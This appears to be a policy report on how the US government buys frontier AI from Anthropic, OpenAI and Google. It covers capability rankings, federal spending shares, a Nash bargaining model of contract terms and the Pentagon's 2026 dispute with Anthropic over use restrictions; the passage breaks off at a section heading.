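# The US government as a customer of competing frontier AI developers

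## Which companies lead in frontier AI, and by what measure

The United States government buys artificial intelligence (AI) from a small group of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the world's most capable models. Since 2025, federal agencies have used these models for office work, programming, research and military planning. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, has obtained some of them for a dollar. The Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, has signed larger agreements and fought with developers over the terms, most bitterly with Anthropic.

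The government paid to develop earlier strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and spy satellites, controlled their designs and had little competition as a customer. Frontier AI is a commercial product that companies sell to millions of other customers. The terms that the government and the companies can demand from each other depend partly on how many companies can supply a first-rate model and how easily one model can replace another. The answers to both questions depend on the measure used.

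### Developers, resellers and integrators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models itself. A model can stop being a frontier model within months as more capable ones are released.

Training starts from a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of words through the network and adjusts the parameters to improve its prediction of the next word. In post-training, the developer gives the network problems and examples, and adjusts the parameters again to favour good answers. Engineers estimate that pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5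 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) operations, or roughly 10²⁶. That requires tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, a lot of electricity, and researchers who know how to keep the run from failing.

Amazon and Microsoft reach government customers mostly as cloud resellers. They run other companies' models in their own data centres and bill customers for using them, so an agency can use Anthropic's Claude models under a contract with Amazon. Several companies often sell the same model. *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis' profile of an OpenAI model, lists three sellers. Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, though none competes for first place. Google is both a developer and a reseller.

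Palantir is an integrator that connects developers' models to a customer's databases, access rules and working routines, and it trains no frontier model. Reselling and integrating can overlap. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a coding product in October 2026 that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The product scored two points below Anthropic's best coding agent at half the cost per task, according to a notice alongside Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Such an intermediary can make it easier to change models, but it has no equal model of its own to substitute if a developer withdraws or the government bans that developer.

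### Capability indexes

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes one of the most closely watched indexes, which it rebuilt around nine tests on 27 October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. In the largest coding test, a model changes real open-source software and gets credit if the project's maintainer would accept the change. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 per cent of the index, which makes it harder for a model to score well because its training data included the answers.

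Three companies were close together at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in mid-November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 (O'Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62, up from its predecessor's 57 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

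A separate index from the research group Epoch AI gives similar results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind and level with Claude Fable 5.1. A single score hides some specialisation, however. When GPT-6 Astra first topped Epoch's index, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that it scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

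Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pass this test, and I would not put much weight on their order. Voters on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better, ranked them quite differently. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on a Chinese news site, reports that Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November, with Meta fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh. The gaps were small. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so Google's leader, 24 points ahead of Fable 5.2, would be expected to win about 53 of 100 contests between them.

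Meta and xAI form the next group. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index and Google's Argon came next with 50, so neither Meta nor xAI can have scored above 50. Both do better on some kinds of work. On the day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place overall, Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 each beat it in the index's test of long office projects.

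The leading Chinese developers are known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October and had the best result of any model in one of the two coding tests, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that a buyer could download, from DeepSeek and Z.AI, scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

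The gap between Chinese models and the leader also depends on the measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version of Artificial Analysis's index and by 12 on the new one. The new tests are harder and more of them are private, and either change could explain the wider gap.

### How long a lead lasts

According to dated headlines from Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on 9 September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead on 22 September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took it on 28 October, and Anthropic had regained it with Fable 5.2 by 11 November. The lead changed three times in nine weeks, and Google held it for two weeks at most.

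Google's ranking was the most erratic. On 3 September its best model ranked tenth, and it had still not released the flagship that its chief executive had promised for June. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) quoted Meta's chief AI officer taunting Google with "gemini who?" A comparison of laboratories by Artificial Analysis (2026) the next day placed Google seventh, behind Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies. On 30 September Google released Argon, which scored 23 points above its previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later it ranked first.

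Individual models go out of date just as fast. Google replaced Argon with Neon in its consumer app seven weeks after launch (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, one of its cheaper models, after seven days. Artificial Analysis already labels GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, as deprecated.

A federal service contract commonly runs for a base year plus up to four optional years. An agency that had picked its suppliers from the rankings of early September would have passed over Google, and by November that would have looked like a mistake. A contract for one named model would have looked even worse. It seems more sensible for a buyer to contract for whatever a supplier currently offers and keep some ability to switch suppliers. A two-week lead also matters very little to agencies, because they have to test and approve a new model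 before using it with sensitive data, and by then it will often have been overtaken.

Staying in the leading group matters more, and the group's membership has been steadier. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the top three laboratories throughout the autumn. Google shared the lead with OpenAI in June 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025), but fell out of the top three for much of 2026.

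The leading model may not be for sale. Google was offering Carbon only to selected users when the model reached first place. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score on the most heavily weighted test in the Artificial Analysis index (2026), but customers could not use it at the time.

### Performance on real work

Indexes favour tasks that a computer can score, but much paid work can't be scored that way. Epoch AI therefore gave models jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, with an average of 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

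In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, and this time they did not tie. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, at about 82%. The two models roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, so a buyer who consulted only the index would have considered them interchangeable. The November results gave buyers with work like Epoch's good reason to prefer Anthropic's model.

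Some of the weaknesses Hong describes help explain how an index could miss such a difference. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A test with one correct answer rarely exposes such faults. No model reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

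The 17-point gap in average scores is weaker evidence than it seems, though. If the November round had about as many tasks as the first, which had 11, the gap amounts to fewer than two tasks. The tasks also all come from a single employer. A larger test of professional work reversed the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law, finance and cybersecurity, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor results in software engineering. The paper describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive, and Neon as overrated.

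Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both do well on real work, and which company ranks higher depends on the task. The case for Google is weaker. These results are of little use to an agency judging models for its own needs. Kan and colleagues deliberately left government out of their benchmark because they wanted fields where the best models would be most valuable, and Artificial Analysis warns in its methodology that its index may not apply directly to every use. An agency that wants to know which model handles benefit claims or maintenance records best will have to run the comparison itself.

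An agency would also have to decide whether a slightly higher score justifies the extra money and time. By O'Shei's account, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis index. Neon scored four points lower, but cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes per task. An agency processing millions of routine documents might reasonably choose the weaker model, while one looking for flaws in military software might not.

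### Revenue and computing power

The list of leaders is different when measured by money and chips, which are a guide to who can afford the next model. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in nearly $120 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Most of that comes from advertising and cloud services, which can support Google through a bad year in AI, as 2026 was until September. Meta has similar support from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on selling their models, so trailing the leaders for long would hurt them sooner.

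Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. Meta and xAI also own large computing clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their capacity, sometimes from competitors. In October 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement to use up to a million of Google's chips. Google is one of Anthropic's most important suppliers and also competes with it for government work.

Measured by resources alone, Google leads both companies that outrank it on the Artificial Analysis index, and Amazon and Microsoft would also count as leaders. That is a reason to treat resources as a measure of how long a company can keep competing. Meta and xAI have had enormous computing resources for years without holding first place for long, so chips and money are not enough to secure a lasting lead.

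### The legal thresholds

State laws classify frontier developers by training compute and revenue rather than by rankings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar thresholds as amended.

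Companies decide for themselves whether the California law covers them, and they rarely disclose how much computing they used to train a model. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025. The law very probably covers OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as well. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon may also be covered because of the models they train themselves.

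The threshold is a crude measure of leadership because it counts the computation used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, competed with some of the best American models of its day. Its published figures of 37 billion parameters active for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the California threshold. A company that has crossed the threshold once also remains a frontier developer in law, however far its later models fall behind. Legislators designed the threshold to identify companies whose models might be dangerous, not to help purchasing officers find the leading developers.

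### The government's own choice of suppliers

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with four developers: OpenAI in June, then Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. This was a fair list of the leaders at the time. Google and OpenAI had been tied at the top of the Artificial Analysis rankings in June, and xAI's Grok 4 overtook both in July. But the Pentagon's choice of suppliers is not a reliable measure of who leads over time. By May 2026 it had fallen out with Anthropic and was arranging for several suppliers to take its place, and six months later Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index.

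Besides capability, federal selection depends on factors such as price, security clearances, presence on classified networks and willingness to accept the government's terms. These are legitimate grounds for choosing a supplier, but they make inclusion on the Pentagon's list, or exclusion from it, poor evidence of whose model is best. OpenAI and Google have no difficulty being selected, and neither does xAI, although it scores lower on the capability indexes. Anthropic was selected in 2025, but the Pentagon did not select it in 2026.

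### Whether the government has a model of its own

No US agency or national laboratory is publicly known to have trained a model comparable to those of the leading companies. The models that led the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's October index came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot.

The Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories, is the US government agency that comes closest to developing frontier AI itself. Its Argonne National Laboratory has trained language models for scientific use in a project called AuroraGPT, on a much smaller scale than the commercial developers. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory arranged to run an OpenAI model on one of its supercomputers. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the department to build a shared AI platform for science, the Genesis Mission. The department then signed agreements with 24 organisations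 to help, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Hardware is only part of the explanation. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 processors, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers use for training. If a training run achieved a third of that speed, the machine could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 80 days. But Livermore bought El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and would have to set that work aside to train a model. It would also need a large team with recent experience of training frontier models, and the companies pay such people far more than a laboratory can. A single run would not be enough, either, because Google released four models in seven weeks.

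The government could in principle have a secret frontier AI programme, but it would have to hide a very large computing effort and the disappearance of many well-known researchers. It would also be hard to explain why the Pentagon has been so willing to fight over access to commercial models. On the public evidence, the government is a non-leading buyer, meaning it has no frontier model of its own and is not its suppliers' main source of revenue. If it loses access to one company's model, it has to get a replacement from another company or use weights that someone else has published.

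## What the US government can bargain with as a customer

The US government buys more goods and services than any other organisation in the world, and many of its suppliers depend on it. The leading AI companies do not, because federal purchases bring in a very small part of their revenue. Most of the government's bargaining power with them therefore has to come from the other suppliers it could turn to and from legal powers that no private customer has.

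### The government's share of Anthropic's revenue

The most complete public figures are for Anthropic, which disclosed its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In July 2025 it announced a two-year agreement to develop prototypes for the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, or an average of at most $100 million a year.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) compares the agreement's ceiling with Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. It gives run-rates of $14 billion in February 2026, when the company's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, and over $47 billion in May. The agreement could therefore supply at most 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in February and 0.2 per cent in May. The share fell because Anthropic's revenue grew, while the agreement's terms stayed the same. The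 run-rate had been only $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026).

A run-rate is a projection that companies like to quote when they are growing, but actual sales lead to the same conclusion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter. At that pace, the company takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. Google's parent, Alphabet, needs less than four hours at its second-quarter pace.

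Anthropic has much bigger customers than the Pentagon. Its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). That averages roughly $1.7 billion each. About 250 others paid at least $10 million a year, and the Pentagon would belong in that group if it spent up to its ceiling.

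Anthropic is more exposed to a general loss of customer confidence than to the loss of any one account. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage charges made up 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year, and that many customers had made no long-term commitment. Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power for years ahead, whether or not it uses it. If the government can frighten other customers, it has far more bargaining power than its own spending would give it.

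### Contract ceilings and actual spending

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government obligates money when it places an order, then pays later. An agreement can end with most of its ceiling unused. On USAspending.gov, the public database of federal awards, the Congressional Research Service found a single contract with Anthropic, for $18,960 from the Department of State.

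The true total must be far higher, because agencies mostly buy Claude through other companies. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government, describes these indirect sales. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Defence contractors also sell the government products that contain Claude or were built with its help. Public records of such sales name the cloud company or integrator and may not mention the model. The database also omits classified contracts.

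Indirect buying of this kind is common among Anthropic's customers. Fried reports that nearly half of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When agencies buy this way, no official can easily add up what they all spend on one developer's models, which makes it hard for the government to use that total to bargain for a discount.

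Anthropic's executives gave better estimates in court statements in March 2026, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises. The head of its public-sector business expected to lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. He had expected annual revenue of more than $500 million from all public-sector customers in 2026. That $500 million would have been 3.6 per cent of the company's run-rate in February, or about 1 per cent of its run-rate in May.

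These estimates are probably too high. Anthropic had a reason to describe large losses because it was asking a court to stop the government's ban on its products, and it might not have won some of the contracts it expected. Even at these estimates, the government was a minor customer. Its future spending mattered more, because Anthropic's public-sector run-rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026 and the company projected multiple billions of dollars within five years.

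The broadest count of federal AI spending, covering all suppliers, is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). They searched a commercial database for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which would be worth $91.8 billion if agencies used every option and placed every order. Pentagon contracts accounted for 98.9 per cent of that potential value.

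The government had committed less than 8% of the contracts' potential value. Both totals are uncertain because the search misses a cloud contract that agencies use to run Claude if the description never mentions AI, and it counts the full value of a large computing contract in which AI is one item among many. The growth rates are even less certain. Obligations rose more than tenfold from the previous batch of contracts, but that batch covered about 20 months and the new one about 30.

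Little of this money seems to reach frontier developers. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a companion article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the suppliers that dominate contract value. All five are integrators, consultancies or research contractors. Even if every obligated dollar had gone to Anthropic, the company would have received about $2.9 billion a year, or 4 per cent of its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

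### When the government was the main customer

The government had a much stronger position in the early market for integrated circuits, the chips that combine many transistors on one piece of silicon. In the 1960s, NASA's Apollo spacecraft and the guidance system of the Air Force's Minuteman II missile both needed small, light and reliable computers. Chips cost too much for most civilian products.

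The economist John Tilton estimated in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) that the government's share of US integrated-circuit production by value fell from 100 per cent in 1962 to 94 in 1963, 85 in 1964, 72 in 1965, 53 in 1966, 43 in 1967 and 37 in 1968. A more recent unsigned history, FAB's *The Pentagon's Chip*, gives the same shares for 1962 and 1965.

The government's purchases rose over those years from $4 million to roughly $115 million, but its share fell by almost two thirds because total production grew faster, from about $4 million to $312 million. Civilian companies had started buying chips because they had become much cheaper. A chip that cost $32 in 1961 cost $1.25 in 1971, according to a history of the industry by FedTech (2018), which credits government orders with making mass production possible. Federal spending on AI could likewise grow quickly for years without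 making the government a more important customer.

Manufacturers at the time thought the orders mattered as much as the research grants. Noyce, then an executive at Fairchild, a leading chip maker, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of initial government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies. He also credited the military with providing a market that made it worthwhile to build factories. Frontier AI developers did not need the military to provide a market, since they had hundreds of millions of users before the Pentagon signed its agreements with them in 2025.

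As the main customer, the government could also shape the industry's structure. The armed services did not want a missile to depend on a single factory, so they often required a second supplier that could make an interchangeable part. The company that designed a chip had to share its drawings, and often its manufacturing methods, with a competitor. This protected the government from production breakdowns and monopoly prices, helped newer firms enter the market, and helped good techniques spread between companies. Designers accepted the arrangement because most available orders required it.

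A second supplier of AI offers much weaker protection, because it sells a different model. Amazon and Google run Claude in their own data centres, but they sell it under Anthropic's terms. An agency that can get Claude from both keeps its access if one data centre fails, but not if Anthropic refuses to serve it. A true second source would need a copy of the model's parameters and the right to supply them on its own terms. A customer that provides 1 per cent of a developer's revenue can't expect the developer to grant these on request.

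### A simple model of the bargaining

Each side's position depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if they don't reach a deal. For the government, that is usually the next best model, minus the money, time and lost performance involved in switching to it.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to predict the result in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Suppose a deal creates a total value of V, the government's outside option is worth g and the supplier's is worth s. The surplus, V − g − s, is what the two gain by agreeing. If the government ends with x and the supplier with V − x, Nash's solution is the x that makes the product (x − g)(V − x − s) as large as possible. That happens when

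x = g + (V − g − s)/2.

Under Nash's bargaining rule, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half the surplus the deal creates. Nash proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions: the two sides waste nothing, sides in identical positions get identical results, the units of measurement don't matter, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen changes nothing. Later versions let a more patient or skilful negotiator take more than half the surplus.

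Suppose the best model is worth 100 to the government, the second best is worth 85, and switching costs 10. For simplicity, also suppose that supplying the best model costs nothing, the rival would charge nothing, and the supplier neither gains nor loses if there is no deal. The government's outside option is then worth 85 − 10 = 75, so a deal for the best model creates a surplus of 100 − 75 = 25. If the two sides split this equally, the government pays 12.5 for a model worth 100, which leaves it with 87.5.

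The result changes with the quality of the rival, the cost of switching and the supplier's other business:

| Case | Government's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Surplus | Government ends with | Supplier ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 75 | 0 | 25 | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Rival model worth only 60 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Switching costs only 2 | 83 | 0 | 17 | 91.5 | 8.5 |
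| Refusal costs the supplier 20 in other business | 75 | −20 | 45 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Dropping a restriction costs the supplier 60 | 75 | 0 | −35 | 75 (no deal) | 0 (no deal) |

If the rival model is worth only 60, the price doubles to 25, so the government loses 12.5. Cutting the switching cost from 10 to 2 gains the government 4, so it would be worth paying up to 4 in advance for software that works with several models. Even with both models unchanged, the government gets nearly everything if refusing a deal would cost the supplier 20 in sales to other customers.

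Economists disagree about whether outside options work this way. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton argued in the 1980s that an outside option matters only if it is better than what a party would get by continuing to bargain. On their account, the two sides would split the 100 equally if the government had no better alternative. Because the government can get 75 elsewhere, the supplier offers 75 and keeps 25. The threatened loss of 20 would not help the government, because the supplier does not want to walk away. It would help only if the supplier started losing customers during the talks. Under both theories, the government does better with a good rival supplier and low switching costs.

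### What switching costs in practice

There are no public figures to replace the invented numbers. The Congressional Research Service lists the difficulty and cost of changing models among the questions Congress might still ask. Agencies have to connect a new model to their data, rewrite the instructions they give it, repeat their tests, train their staff and get security approvals. According to the District Court, Anthropic received its top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but he gave those that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so.

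It is just as hard to say how much worse the second-best model would be. The close scores at the top of the Artificial Analysis index suggest a small gap. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some federal officials thought in March that Anthropic was a big reason the United States was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence. Officials who had built their work around Claude may have valued it far above its rivals. They may also have counted the trouble of switching as a difference in quality.

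A customer is locked in when switching costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Suppose a rival improves its model until it is worth 105 to an agency, while the agency's current model is still worth 100. At equal prices, an agency that would have to spend 10 to switch would stay, and its supplier could raise the price by almost 5 without losing the account. Before the first contract, the agency can choose freely, so suppliers have good reason to offer a low price at the start and hope to recover the money at renewal.

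### When a restriction prevents a deal

Offering a developer more money may not settle a disagreement over use restrictions, which forbid certain uses of a model even if they are legal. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has insisted that its AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose.

In the starting example, suppose the supplier counts dropping a restriction as a loss of 60. That figure might include the customers and researchers it expects to lose, as well as the value it places on its principles. The government will pay at most 25 for the better model, because at any higher price it would do better with the rival. The supplier wants at least 60, so no price satisfies both, and they make no deal even though both have bargained sensibly.

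A penalty for refusing can make a deal possible, but it has to be large. If refusal costs the supplier 20 in other business, the supplier will accept 40, which is still more than the 25 the government will pay. The penalty has to exceed 35. At 45, the supplier gives in and ends 40 worse off than if it had never dealt with the government, which ends with 80. Such a threat can therefore produce an agreement that leaves the two sides with less in total, here 40 instead of the 75 they would have had if they had parted without a penalty.

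The obvious compromise is to leave the restriction in place. If the government hardly needs the forbidden uses, the restricted model might be worth 97 to it instead of 100. The surplus would be 22, and the government would end with 86, 11 more than it would get from the rival.

A government with several suppliers may still refuse to make an exception for one company, because other companies will hear about it. If three of them then demand their own restrictions, and the government loses 4 from each, it gains 11 on the first contract but loses 12 on the others. A rule that applies to every company also makes refusal more believable, since an official who has no authority to make exceptions cannot be talked into one. But the rule also prevents a deal when an exception would have done little harm.

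Similar reasoning appears in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He was claiming that the government had alternatives to Anthropic, but his point was also a reason not to disturb the terms those vendors had accepted. Anthropic wanted to keep only two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Accepting those two alone may have done little harm to the government's interests, but setting a precedent could have done much more.

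### Powers that private customers lack

A private company that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, complain or sue. The government can also use public powers that affect the supplier's dealings with everybody else.

**Exclusion.** An agency can designate a supplier a supply chain risk, formally finding that its product endangers national security, and use the designation to keep the product out of contracts and subcontracts. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and courts have since struck down one designation and upheld the other. The harm to a supplier depends on how much of its business the designation covers. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude as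 a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic would lose a small part of its revenue on Amodei's reading, but on Hegseth's it could also have lost any customer that wanted to keep military contracts, including Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing power.

The **Defense Production Act**, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them first. It also lets the government finance production through loans and purchases. Presidents have used it for metals, medical supplies during the COVID pandemic and, more recently, minerals. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, but did not.

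No court has decided whether the Act can remove a use restriction. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could answer that it wants the same model under a different contract. The District Court's findings would help the government, because the court found that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government's argument would be weaker if the developer had trained the model to refuse restricted uses, because the government would then be demanding a new product, which it might find hard to specify.

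The Department of Commerce can use export controls to restrict foreign access to a technology on national security grounds, and giving access to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. A company that serves customers worldwide over the internet may find it hard to tell which ones it can still serve. When Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off for all customers until the department relented.

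**Security clearances.** A company needs a facility clearance and cleared staff to do classified work. The government decides who gets clearances and how quickly. This power differs from the others because delays also harm the government. If it clears only one frontier developer, it has no alternative supplier for classified work, however well other developers rank publicly.

### Whether to use these powers in a contract dispute

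The government's best argument for acting as more than a customer is that a developer can set almost any terms it likes if refusing the government would lose it less than 1 per cent of its sales. If the government may respond only as a customer, a private company could decide, through its usage policy, what the armed forces and intelligence agencies do with an essential technology. Voters, who can remove a president and members of Congress, have no control over a supplier's terms of service. On this view, Congress and the courts should set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a supplier that disagrees should persuade them to change those limits.

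Officials may also think it safer in practice to insist on clear authority at the start, and to show other suppliers that refusal has serious consequences. An agency may depend on a model by the time a disagreement emerges, and a dispute over what a restriction means could come in the middle of a military operation, when the prospect of damages years later would be of no use. National security law gives officials considerable discretion over whom to trust, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld one of the designations against Anthropic.

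Opponents reply that the government can protect itself by choosing another supplier. The District Court accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help it move off Claude. Congress also created these powers for particular dangers. A supply chain risk designation is supposed to identify a product that could harm the country, while the Defense Production Act secures products that the country needs. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both in the same meeting, which made it harder to believe that either finding would rest on the facts. Officials may later need contractors and judges to trust a designation of a supplier that really has been compromised.

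Exclusion also harms people who have no part in the dispute. Anthropic's commercial chief told the court that negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions had been disrupted, and that one financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract because of the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that months later the company still warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company also lists a change in the government's view of it among the risks of selling to agencies. Prospectuses tend to mention every conceivable risk, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but any developer can read the same warning and decide that federal work isn't worth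 the trouble.

That would hurt the government in later negotiations. In the example above, a threat that costs the supplier 20 gains the government 10. If the threat persuades the second-best supplier to stay out of the next competition, and the best remaining rival is worth 60 instead of 85, the government loses 12.5 in that negotiation alone, more than the threat gained. If the other suppliers instead stay and become more willing to accept the government's terms, the threat could leave the government better off overall.

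Forcing a company to cooperate could also leave the government with outdated models, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a thought experiment that draws on experience of working at a frontier developer. The government may get the model it demanded, but competitors will release better ones within months. To stay ahead, it needs the company to keep improving its models, which depends on a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. If those who object leave and the rest slow down, the government ends up controlling a developer that has fallen behind. The government has not yet tried to compel a frontier developer to retrain a model, but the argument is stronger for AI than for steel, because a seized mill can go on making the same steel for years.

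## The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies

The Pentagon made its first large agreements with frontier AI developers in 2025, through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces. The office signed with OpenAI in June and announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each company agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from combat to office administration, and each agreement was worth up to $200 million.

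The Pentagon initially committed about 1 per cent of the agreements' combined $800 million ceiling. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the official notice of the July awards, lists an initial obligation of $1,999,998 for each company. (It names the third company as AIQ Phase LLC, evidently the entity through which xAI signed.) OpenAI had received the same amount in June, bringing the initial total for the four companies to just under $8 million.

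By the end of March 2026, officials had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by only one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards. OpenAI may have earned more from classified or indirect sales. But the $200 million in the headlines was a limit, and the public record does not show any of the four companies approaching it.

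### Why the Pentagon chose four suppliers

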